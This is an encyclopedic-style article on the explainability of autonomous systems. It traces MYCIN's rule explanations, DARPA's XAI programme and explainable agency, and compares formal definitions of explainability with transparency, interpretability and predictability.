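# Explainability of autonomous systems: what it means to convey reasoning, and what makes an explanation good

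## Background: how machines came to explain their actions

In research on autonomous systems, explainability is a machine's ability to convey to people the reasons for its actions. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1970s, when programs that gave medical advice began to print the rules behind that advice. They have since faced the same problem with models that learn from data, and with robots and simulated characters that carry out plans. Engineers can solve part of it by recording how a system reached a decision. The rest depends on the person who receives the explanation, so psychologists and philosophers have also written on the subject.

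### The parts of an explanation

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn, leading its passenger to ask why. Suppose the screen shows a short answer: the usual road is closed. The explainer is the car's own software, though it could also be a separate program or an employee of the company that runs the car. The thing that needs explaining, the *explanandum*, is the turn, and the audience is the passenger. The situation is a moving car in which the passenger has a few seconds to read. The purpose is most likely to reassure the passenger that the car is still heading for the right address. An engineer who looks into the same turn the next morning has more time and a different purpose, and also needs to know where the report of the closure came from and whether the route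 planner compared any other detours.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, cite preliminary findings that the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but that emergency braking was inactive. They argue that such a car should itself be able to explain what happened to its user, insurers, the authorities and the public, in terms that suit each, without experts having to comb through log files. This is demanding, because an account of what the car perceived would leave out that people had set up the system with emergency braking inactive.

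People want explanations for different reasons. A passenger wants to predict what the car will do next, an engineer wants to correct a fault, and a student using a medical program wants to learn medicine. Someone harmed by a decision may want to contest it, and after an accident, investigators and lawyers need to establish who was responsible. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Its example for users is a care robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" so that a frail person learns what to expect.

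*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the developers of the early medical program MYCIN, includes acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation. The developers argued that physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for a treatment, must understand the program's advice and sometimes need persuading. Persuasion differs from the other purposes because an explanation can persuade without being accurate.

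*Autonomous system* is a broad term here. Winfield and colleagues quote the draft standard's definition of it as a system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human intervention. The standard IEEE later published covers care robots, vehicles with automated driving, and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. MYCIN therefore counts as an autonomous system, even though a doctor made the final decision.

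The passenger asked about one turn, so the answer is a *local* explanation. A *global* explanation covers how the system behaves in general, such as how the car weighs journey time against tolls and road closures. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, make the same distinction for learned models, with a local explanation accounting for one outcome and a global explanation accounting for all of them. Several local explanations may not amount to a global one. For example, a passenger who knows why the car turned today can't infer what it will do when the toll road is quicker.

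Explanations also differ in where they come from. The route planner may have recorded that it dropped the usual road because of a closure, and the software may read that record out. Alternatively, a separate program may look at the turn and the map afterwards and compose a reason that fits. The closure may have been why the car turned, but this method doesn't guarantee it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) notes that such *post-hoc* explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. The extreme case is what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification, an argument that the decision is correct with no link to how the system reached it. The timing of the answer doesn't matter, because a record that the car reads out a week later still comes from the decision process.

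### Programs that replayed their rules

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a system that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them with. It used if-then rules that medical experts had supplied. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command, RULE, that displayed in the programming language LISP the rule MYCIN was currently evaluating. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the group's weekly meetings saw that a physician could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

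Both commands use a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the history tree. Each node holds a goal, such as identifying an organism, and the question the program asked the physician to reach it, or the rules it tried and whether each succeeded. WHY moves up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moves down it. In their sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule that needs the answer. Under this rule, given three findings the program already has, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the goal above, identifying the organism. Typing HOW and the number of a finding displays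 the rule that established it, or "You said so" if the physician had typed it in.

Physicians seemed to want programs that could explain their decisions. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians who were already interested, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were those who replied out of 149 at Stanford and nearby. They were also rating the idea of explanations rather than explanations they had used.

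Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and finding that its explanation facility did little to help them. One example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so MYCIN could print the rule without being able to justify it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay on the difficulty of explaining this rule in April 1975, three months after joining the project. MYCIN's explanations also lacked a medical reason for the order of some steps. It tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it might consider alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 has a lower number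 than rule 543.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program translated its code directly into explanations, so they always matched what it did, whereas text that a programmer writes in advance may not. But the explanations were full of bookkeeping details. One of them lists how the program added a thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and the reader has to work out that the patient will get a smaller dose. The program also could not give the medical reason for a reduction, because its programmers had needed that knowledge to write it but the program did not need it to run. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. His solution, a system named XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer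 to write the dosing program from a store of medical facts and principles. XPLAIN kept a record of each step and could use it to explain the reasons for what the dosing program did.

MYCIN's developers also found that the program did not use earlier exchanges when it interpreted a question, and that a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

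The replay accurately showed the rules the program had used, but people were dissatisfied because it left out information they wanted and included details they didn't want. By 1993, Swartout and a colleague, Johanna Moore, had drawn on this experience to write a list of criteria for explanation.

### Learned models and DARPA's programme

Models that learn from data lack even the explicit rules of earlier systems. A deep neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, and reading them would not help a passenger or a doctor understand its actions. The best-known response came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which drew up a programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in 2015. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Dazeley and colleagues put the funding at 75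 million dollars.

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies for making models explainable. The first is to alter deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise, or to train an additional network that generates explanations. The second is to use kinds of model whose structure a person can follow from the start. The third is model induction, in which researchers treat the finished model as a black box, observe how its outputs change with its inputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. Because the explanation comes from the simpler model, it is post hoc and can be wrong about the original.

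Eleven teams built explainable systems. Eight worked on data analytics, where an analyst has to decide whether to believe a model's reading of images and other data. Six, including three of those eight, worked on autonomy, where an operator has to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. The user studies had about 12,700 participants. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 summary of the studies, Turek reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations. This preference is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

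Dazeley and colleagues complain that most applications of XAI explain how a model reached one decision from one piece of data. Such an explanation helps a developer check that an image classifier responds to the right part of a picture. It is less useful to a passenger whose self-driving car turned because of its destination, its planned route and its belief that a road was closed.

### Agents that pursue goals over time

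Sado and colleagues call work on this problem goal-driven XAI, to distinguish it from data-driven XAI. It is older than DARPA's programme but has drawn far fewer researchers. In 1994 W. Lewis Johnson described agents for tactical air combat that recorded their decisions during a mission, explained them on request and answered questions about what they would have done in other circumstances. Michael van Lent and colleagues did the same for small military units in 2004.

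Another approach uses BDI agents, programs that make decisions from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). The program can log its beliefs and goals as it acts. Since these are recorded in symbols that people can read, Sado and colleagues consider it straightforward to generate an explanation by selecting the logged beliefs and goals that led to an action. In their example, a boy opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Selecting well is harder, since not everything in the log helps the listener.

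Langley and colleagues gave the general problem a name, *explainable agency*, in 2017. They had in mind an agent that receives instructions, makes a plan, carries it out with little or no human contact and then answers for it, like a military robot at a debriefing. Its task is to record the decisions it makes while planning, acting and monitoring, to produce a summary that people can follow, and to answer questions about particular choices. They thought this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, which is what a recommender system does. The combat agents of 1994 and 2004 did not meet the description, because they reacted to events with knowledge that people had given them and did not generate plans. Langley and colleagues require four abilities:

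- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It can report what it actually did, in as much detail as the listener needs, and relate those actions to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, including what looks better in hindsight and what it would have done in other situations.
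- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, even if its internal format is quite different.

For the unfamiliar turn, a full answer might be that the car had planned to take the usual road, received news of the closure on the way, compared two detours and took the one it predicted would be quicker. A log of the car's route would not contain enough information to give that answer. Langley and colleagues therefore call for an *episodic memory*, a store of the options the agent considered and its reasons for choosing among them. The agent also needs a way to represent its choices in human terms and a way to find the relevant part of the memory when someone asks a question.

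They knew of no system that had all four abilities, and their two-page proposal does not present one. It also assumes an agent that searches through possible plans, so it is unclear what a car steered by one large neural network would record.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites the 2017 proposal and addresses questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?". *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a way to explain planning agents that take policies into account and are written in Answer Set Programming, a logic-based language. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write that engineers still have to choose between symbolic systems, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually scale better. One of their cases, a hospital triage prototype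 named DAISY, applies rules that clinicians specify, much as MYCIN did, so that people can examine how it arrives at its suggestions.

Langley and colleagues cautioned that the four abilities they listed "say little about the quality of systems that have them". The car could list every detour it compared without helping the passenger understand its choice. The researchers wanted evaluations to centre on human judgements, and suggested having people rate how clear and suitable the answers are and how far they trust the agent. As a more objective test, they suggested checking whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in a new situation.

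## Definitions of explainability compared

Langley and colleagues described what a planning agent should be able to explain, while other researchers have tried to define explainability for any kind of system. Most agree that someone or something gives a person information about a system, which helps the person understand it better. They disagree about how much of this has to happen for the system to count as explainable, and whether the information has to be true.

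### The user's understanding or the designer's intent

Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as "the ability for the human user to understand the agent's logic". They wrote about agents that learn from data, and they put the idea into a formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

L is the algorithm that has learned from a set of examples. If a robot has learned to recognise icy ground from photographs, R is the photographs, F is the features of each one, such as its pixels, and T is the labels "icy" and "dry". The interpretation I is a function that turns L's logic into something a person can follow, such as a picture that highlights the shiny patches L responded to. E is the explanation, which here means what the user comes to understand from the picture, not the picture itself.

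On this account, explainability is an understanding the user achieves, so two users can get different explanations from the same picture. The formula doesn't show this, because no term on its right-hand side represents the user. Rosenfeld and Richardson account for this difference with a separate term, explicitness, which is how readily the intended user understands I. They also treat faithfulness, the similarity between the logic in I and in L, as a matter of degree.

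*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, defines explainability as any action or procedure by a model "with the intent of clarifying or detailing its internal functions". This definition doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation, so a display that confused every user would qualify as long as its designers meant it to clarify.

### Naming the audience and the explainer

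Requirements engineers need a definition of explainability that they can write into a specification of what a system must do. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) first define an explanation of X for a target group as a representation of some information that makes any representative member of the group who processes it understand X. They then call a system explainable if some means can produce such a representation.

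Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The message log contains the reason, but in a form that only an engineer could use, so it doesn't count as an explanation for an average driver. A symbol on the map at the accident site might. A representative driver has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so the symbol can still count even if one driver can't read maps. The means of producing an explanation can be the system itself, another system or a human expert. Bohlender and Köhl even include a manual, which engineers write before anyone uses the system, as a way of explaining what the system can do.

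Later that year Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, developed this into a fuller definition. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, restate it in a common notation, which comes to this:

- An explanation E is a piece of information that makes any representative R of a target group G understand an explanandum X, in respect of an aspect Y, when R processes it in a context C.
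- A system S is explainable if and only if some means M is able to produce such an E in C.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. The papers differed widely on what a system should explain, from its parameters to its goals, its accuracy and what it knows about the user. The researchers therefore left this open as a variable:

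- For an aspect X of a system S, an addressee A and a context C, S is explainable if and only if there is an entity E, the explainer, who enables A to understand X in C by giving a corpus of information I.

Here E stands for the explainer, whereas before it stood for the explanation. To compare the two definitions, suppose a delivery robot avoids a footbridge, takes a longer route by road and arrives ten minutes late. Its sensors had measured a surface temperature below zero, and its program rules out bridges that may be icy. While the customer waits at the door, a message on their phone gives this reason.

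| Element | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | S: the robot | S: the robot |
| What needs explaining | X: the detour; Y: why the robot rejected the footbridge | X: the decision to reject the footbridge |
| Who or what explains | M: the robot's messaging software | E: the robot's messaging software |
| The explanation | E: the message about ice | I: the message about ice |
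| Audience | G: the company's customers; R: a typical one | A: this customer |
| Context | C: waiting at the door, with a phone | C: waiting at the door, with a phone |

The robot is explainable on both definitions if its message works. It fails both if the audience is instead a technician who suspects a faulty sensor, because the technician needs the temperature reading and the threshold. On either definition, then, calling a robot explainable makes little sense without saying what it can explain and to whom. The definitions differ over the audience. Chazette and colleagues refer to an addressee, who can be one particular customer, while Köhl and colleagues refer to anyone typical of a group. A company that writes a specification before it has any customers can only refer to a group.

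Neither definition requires the robot itself to give the explanation. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022), a longer version of their paper, describes a patient who can't interpret a diagnosis system's output until a physician explains it. Their definition allows the physician to act as a mediator, so the system could count as explainable to the patient. They prefer a narrower reading for their own work, in which a system meant for patients has to explain itself to them directly. Under the broader reading, almost any system would qualify if the company employed enough experts to answer users' questions.

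### Lower bars and a standard

Later definitions keep most of these variables but change how much an explanation has to achieve. Leue and colleagues also restate two of these later definitions. In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani and colleagues (2023) define an explanation as making X interpretable by a target group. In *Explainability Engineering Challenges*, Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff (2024) define it as making X understandable by the group with respect to a goal. Both definitions require the system itself to be able to produce explanations, whereas Köhl and colleagues allow any means of producing them.

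In Chazette's doctoral thesis (2023), an explanation only has to contribute to the addressee's understanding. Speith and Steffen (2025) likewise describe explainability as providing information about some aspect of a thing so that people understand it better, although Speith co-wrote both of the stricter definitions above. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because explaining often takes several exchanges. If the customer reads the message about ice and then asks whether the robot will take the same detour tomorrow, the customer doesn't yet fully understand the detour, but it would be odd to deny that the message was an explanation. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) similarly defines an explanation as any sequence of observations that improves a person's understanding of the explanandum.

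The international standards body ISO (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. The March draft defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The drafters took their definition of transparency from ISO's 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, but wrote their own for explainability. They add in a note that people can also interpret a system by observing it, so explainability isn't limited to producing explanations. A robot with a short, readable list of rules could therefore be explainable without sending a message. Under the draft, the reasons can be either rationales or justifications, so they can include considerations that would support a decision but played no part in it.

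### Two systems, two contexts and a requirement of proof

Leue and colleagues combine the definitions of Köhl, Bersani, Chazette and Schwammberger into one. In their first version, an explanation is information that contributes to a representative's understanding of X in a context C, with a goal θ. They then separate the system that explains, S_E, from the system whose behaviour needs explaining, S_X, and give each its own context. A system is self-explainable when S_E and S_X are the same.

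In their example, Bob tries to order from a smart coffee machine, fails several times and gives up. An app on his phone later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The app is S_E and the machine is S_X, and the explanation reaches Bob at a different time and place from the failure. Separate contexts make it possible to specify when an explanation should come. For example, a specification could require the delivery robot to explain its detour before it sets off, on the way or on arrival.

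Leue and colleagues present the separation of the two systems as a departure from all earlier definitions, but Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system or a person to do the explaining. The separate contexts do seem new among the definitions Leue and colleagues compare. The new wording also leaves unclear which system is explainable. Leue and colleagues call S_E explainable when they introduce the definition, but they list the explainability of S_X as a requirement. If a phone app explains the robot's detour, most people would say that the robot is explainable and the app explains it.

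Including the goal makes sense, because a message that reassures a customer may be useless for a repair. But Leue and colleagues mention customer satisfaction and trust as possible goals, and a pleasant falsehood can achieve both, at least for a while. Their final definition rules this out by requiring an explanation to consist of "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to the representative's understanding. Since they define an explainable system as one that can produce explanations, a system that can't prove its accounts correct is no longer explainable.

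| Definition | What the audience should understand | Who or what explains | Audience | Context | Success required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | The agent's logic | An interpretation of the learning algorithm | The human user | Not specified | The user has understood |
| Köhl and colleagues | An aspect of X | Any means | A typical member of a group | One | The means can make this person understand |
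| Chazette and colleagues | An aspect of the system | Any entity | An addressee | One | The explainer enables the addressee to understand |
| Bersani and colleagues | X | A means the system has | A group | One | The system can make X interpretable |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | X, with respect to a goal | A means the system has | A group | One | The system can make X understandable |
| ISO (draft) | The reasons for the behaviour | Not specified | A given human audience | Not specified | The audience can comprehend the reasons |
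| Leue and colleagues (final) | X, with respect to a goal | A means of the explaining system | A typical member of a group | Two | The system can produce provably correct information that measurably helps |

### Five cases that separate the definitions

Suppose the message about ice is accurate but in Finnish, and the customer reads only English. For Rosenfeld and Richardson, the robot has no explainability because the customer has understood nothing. Bohlender and Köhl say that something a person can't process isn't an explanation for that person, and give the example of a spoken message for a deaf driver. For Köhl and colleagues, the result depends on the target group. If the specification names "customers in Helsinki", the robot is explainable because a typical member reads Finnish, even though this customer doesn't. A manufacturer could exploit this by defining the group as the people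 who already understand its messages. For Chazette and colleagues, the robot isn't explainable to this customer unless a neighbour translates the message and counts as a mediator. Under the ISO draft, the message is an explanation but doesn't make the robot explainable to this audience. The draft defines an explanation as a reason expressed "in a way that humans can understand", and many humans understand Finnish.

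Suppose the message is in clear English, but the customer still misunderstands it, concluding from "the footbridge may be icy" that the city has closed the bridge. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, the robot isn't explainable to this user, at least not yet. Köhl and colleagues require only that a typical customer understand, so one careless reader doesn't matter. If half the customers made the same mistake, however, it would be hard to argue that the typical customer understands.

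The definition by Chazette and colleagues is harder to apply to this customer, because an explainer can enable someone to understand and that person can still fail to. But they say one advantage of defining explainability through understanding is that researchers can measure it with questionnaires or usability tests. Those methods record what people actually understood, so in practice a message that only gave people the opportunity to understand would score badly. The customer's confidence wouldn't settle whether the customer understood. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish real understanding from the feeling of having understood, and they warn that even useful results can mislead. For example, an engineer who receives the fix for a bug can apply it without understanding the bug.

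Suppose the app says that the footbridge was closed when it was open. A customer who reads the message correctly and believes it has understood the message but not the detour. Bohlender and Köhl explicitly exclude such messages. They require a faithful explanation to carry information about the explanandum, and they use "information" in a sense that rules out falsehood. The definitions of Köhl and Chazette have no separate clause about truth, and rely on the word "understand" to exclude false messages. Rosenfeld and Richardson's terms are in tension on this point, because the user has to understand the agent's logic but can form an explanation from an interpretation that isn't very faithful to it.

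A true message can also give the wrong reason. For example, the bridge may have been crowded that afternoon, which would have been a sensible reason to avoid it, but the robot never checked for crowds. If the app tells the customer that the bridge was crowded, the message is true but doesn't give the robot's actual reason. It can still count as an explanation under the ISO draft, which allows justifications, but not under a definition that requires the customer to understand why the robot took the detour.

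The last case is a robot that keeps an accurate record of its reasons and would display them if a customer tapped a button marked "Why?", but no customer ever does. Köhl, Bersani, Schwammberger and Leue would count the robot as explainable, because they require only an ability. It isn't clear whether Rosenfeld and Richardson would, because they refer both to an ability to understand and to an understanding that the user has achieved. Under the definition in Barredo Arrieta's survey, the robot has not yet done anything that would count. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) handles this case best, because it defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining", which separates it from the act of explaining.

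Bohlender and Köhl object that the ability to explain can be too little by itself, because a system might have it and still not explain itself when someone asks. They leave the problem for later work but suggest that adding contexts to the definition would help. An engineer could then specify that the robot must be able to explain a detour at the customer's door, not only in the manufacturer's workshop.

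### Whether an explanation has to be correct

Of these cases, the false message causes the most serious disagreement. Leue and colleagues exclude it by definition. Their reasons are spread through the paper, but they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People want explanations for a purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a system or how to act safely.
2. Only correct information gives them a sound basis for this.
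3. Engineers build these systems from models, so a system can derive explanations from models that engineers have proved correct.
4. The definition of an explanation should include whatever an explanation needs in order to serve its purpose.

It follows that explanations should be provably correct by definition. The first premise is hard to dispute. To support the second, Leue and colleagues describe an ambulance driver approaching a hard-to-see junction who asks a traffic management system for the quickest safe way through. The system sends a route and live images so the driver can check it. A wrong answer could kill someone. Leue and colleagues wrote this case to try out their requirements, so it illustrates the premise but doesn't test it.

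The premise that an explanation must be true looks weaker when less is at stake. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) suggest that when a service robot has surprised its user, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) hold that an explanation presented as reflecting a model typically has to be faithful to it, but they allow an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

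Speith and Steffen distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude to how reliable a thing is, from trustworthiness, which is how reliable it actually is. A false explanation can increase trust, but it doesn't help the person judge whether that trust is deserved. Designers also can't be sure what users will do with an answer. A customer who hears that the footbridge was closed might accept the delay, then see people crossing the bridge, follow them and slip on the ice. The second premise therefore seems right for most purposes that users would endorse, though not for every purpose a company might have.

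The third premise holds for only some systems. Engineers can model a rule that rejects bridges below zero degrees, and prove that the message about ice follows from the rule and the sensor reading. If a neural network uses photographs to classify bridges as icy, they may have no comparable model of what it classifies as ice. Leue and colleagues note that getting a completely correct model of a system's surroundings is a problem, because such models idealise. The robot might be able to prove that it turned away because its sensor reported ice, but not that there was any ice on the bridge.

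Requiring proof also excludes explanations that are true but unproven. Suppose an employee of the delivery company reads the robot's log and correctly tells the customer that the robot was avoiding ice. Under the final definition, this wouldn't be an explanation without a proof. The word "measurably" causes a similar problem, since nobody is going to test the customer. If it means only that someone could measure the improvement, it adds little to the earlier wording.

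The fourth premise, which Leue and colleagues leave unstated, is the weakest, because a bad explanation is normally still an explanation. They had earlier defined a *good* explanation as one that is correct and measurably helps people understand. By moving both conditions into the definition of an explanation, they make every explanation good and leave no word for the bad ones. Researchers need such a word because much of their work is finding out how faithful an explanation is. In their conclusion, Leue and colleagues concede that the two conditions aren't necessary for explanations, and say they include them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. That is a reason to require correctness in a specification, but it doesn't show that an incorrect explanation isn't an explanation.

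Bohlender and Köhl offer a better argument for a similar conclusion. If an explanation has to make people understand X, and understanding X means getting it right, then a false account can't be an explanation of X. This argument needs no premise about proof, but it does have to allow some simplification, since "the footbridge may be icy" leaves out the sensor, the threshold and the route planner. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests how much simplification to allow. To answer a "why" question successfully, a speaker needs an accurate causal model of what happened, at a level of detail that matches the decisions the listener faces. A customer deciding whether to walk across the bridge needs to know about the ice, but not that the sensor read −0.4 degrees.

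Distinguishing the two words makes the dispute more manageable. *Explanation* can cover any account offered of the system's behaviour, including bad ones, while *explainable* can be reserved for a system that is able to give its audience a correct understanding. A robot that tells customers the bridge was closed would be giving an explanation of its detour without being explainable in that respect. Proof would be an additional requirement for systems such as the one that guides the ambulance.

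Sheh and Monteath take a similar approach to the word *explanation*. They classify explanations without disqualifying any, and their categories show what a specification could ask for:

- *Source* separates *introspective* explanations, which come from the decision process itself, from post-hoc ones, which they call *rationalisations*. Many explanations fall in between.
- *Depth* concerns how far back the explanation goes. It may cover only how the system used the facts of the present case, or also how training and experience made it use them in that way. A robot that took the long way round a building might answer that Fred had told it to go that way last week, which is an explanation of the deeper kind.
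- *Scope* is roughly the difference between local and global explanations.

By their account, infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They would accept a rationalisation when a service robot surprises its user, but they demand the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance. They also warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have received, which is a reason to tell them. A customer reading a message on a phone at the door can treat it with more caution if they know that a separate program composed it, but a stricter definition would not help them.

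So far these definitions seem to have had little influence on research into learned models. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to examine 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They report that 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. When the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88 per cent, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is wide. They think the field still has no consensus on what an explanation is, and they ask researchers to state at least what they are explaining and to whom, which are two of the variables that Köhl and colleagues set out in 2019. They consider some kinds of explanation well defined, such as the counterfactual, which identifies the smallest change to the input that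 would have altered the result. But a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still be useless, for instance if it tells an applicant that being younger would have changed the decision.

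## Explainability distinguished from transparency, interpretability and predictability

Suppose a city asks a manufacturer to make its delivery robots explainable. The manufacturer might publish the robots' code, switch to a simpler model, keep better logs or make the robots behave more regularly. All of this could be worth doing without telling a single customer why a robot took the long way round. There is a word for each of these improvements, but authors disagree about which word goes with which, and some treat several of them as synonyms. Here they have the following meanings:

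- *Transparency* is the availability of appropriate information about a system to the people concerned, whether or not it includes reasons.
- *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from the model itself.
- *Traceability* is the availability of records that let someone reconstruct what a system did, or how its developers built it.
- *Predictability* is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do.
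- *Explainability* is a system's capacity to convey the reasons for its behaviour so that a given audience can understand them.

All five come in degrees and depend on the audience, since an engineer can interpret or predict things that a customer can't.

### Cases that separate the properties

If the manufacturer publishes the code and weights of the neural network that plans the routes, outside researchers can rerun the network and check the company's claims, but the customer gains almost nothing. Even an engineer who reads every line of code finds mostly instructions to multiply and add, because the criteria for choosing a route are in the weights. ISO's draft defines a *closed box* as a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, and an *opaque box* as one that doesn't hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note in the draft, millions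 of parameters don't usually count as intelligible, so publishing the weights opens a closed box but leaves it opaque. A garden-watering controller that follows ten plain rules is closed but not opaque if its maker locks the rules inside the device. Anyone who can open it can understand the rules, but the gardener, who can't see them, still doesn't know why the lawn is dry.

Published information about a system can also be incomplete. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency: functional (knowing the algorithm), structural (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data). Creel argues that a person can have one without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so a description of it doesn't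 reveal the code. The customer is asking about the afternoon of the detour, and neither the algorithm nor the code reveals what the robot's camera recorded then.

A system can be explainable without being interpretable. For example, a warehouse robot's planner might compare a hundred thousand routes with a scoring function that nobody can follow as a whole, and the manufacturer might keep the code secret. If the planner logs which considerations changed its ranking of the best routes, the robot can still report that it waited because a forklift was blocking aisle 6 and every other aisle was longer. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) states that explanations generated directly from the deciding module, or from a log of what it did and the factors it considered, give a high level of confidence that they reflect the actual reasons.

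Systems that are explainable without being transparent at all are harder to find. Once a robot says why it waited, some information about it is available, even if its code, training data and error rate remain secret. The only clear case is a robot that could explain itself but whose owner has switched that function off. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* argues that transparency, though often considered a prerequisite for explainability, isn't entirely one, because model-agnostic methods can make a network more explainable without access to its workings. This is right if any account of the network's behaviour counts as an explanation, but such accounts are post hoc, and secrecy makes their errors harder to catch.

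A lift is predictable without being explainable. A passenger who presses 4 expects to arrive at the fourth floor, and nearly always does, but the lift can't give reasons for what it does. People notice this only when it passes them while they are waiting, and they can't tell whether it is full, responding to a fire alarm or broken. The delivery robot may be explainable without being predictable. If it chooses routes from live traffic data, it can explain every detour afterwards, but the customer can't predict next week's detours without that data. Langley and colleagues suggested testing explanations by whether people can predict what an agent will do. Such a test needs a comparison with people who received no explanation, since, as with the lift, they may predict just as well.

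A crash recorder provides traceability because an investigator can use its record of a car's speed, steering and braking to reconstruct the last seconds before an impact. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars with simple recorders whose data showed what went wrong but not why. If an investigator works out the reason from such data, the reasoning comes from the investigator rather than the car. A robot that answers "why?" and stores nothing is explainable in the moment, but nobody can later check what it said.

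### The IEEE account

IEEE approved IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the 2021 draft, say the standard needed its own definition of transparency because existing guidelines define the term vaguely and in different ways. In the draft, transparency means that a system or its designers pass honest information to a stakeholder. The information must also be relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and be presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder.

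*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the opening words of the published definition, which are the same as the draft's. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, a study that applied the published standard to a robot, paraphrases the rest in terms close to the draft's: relevant information about causes, in a comprehensible form, that avoids misapprehension.

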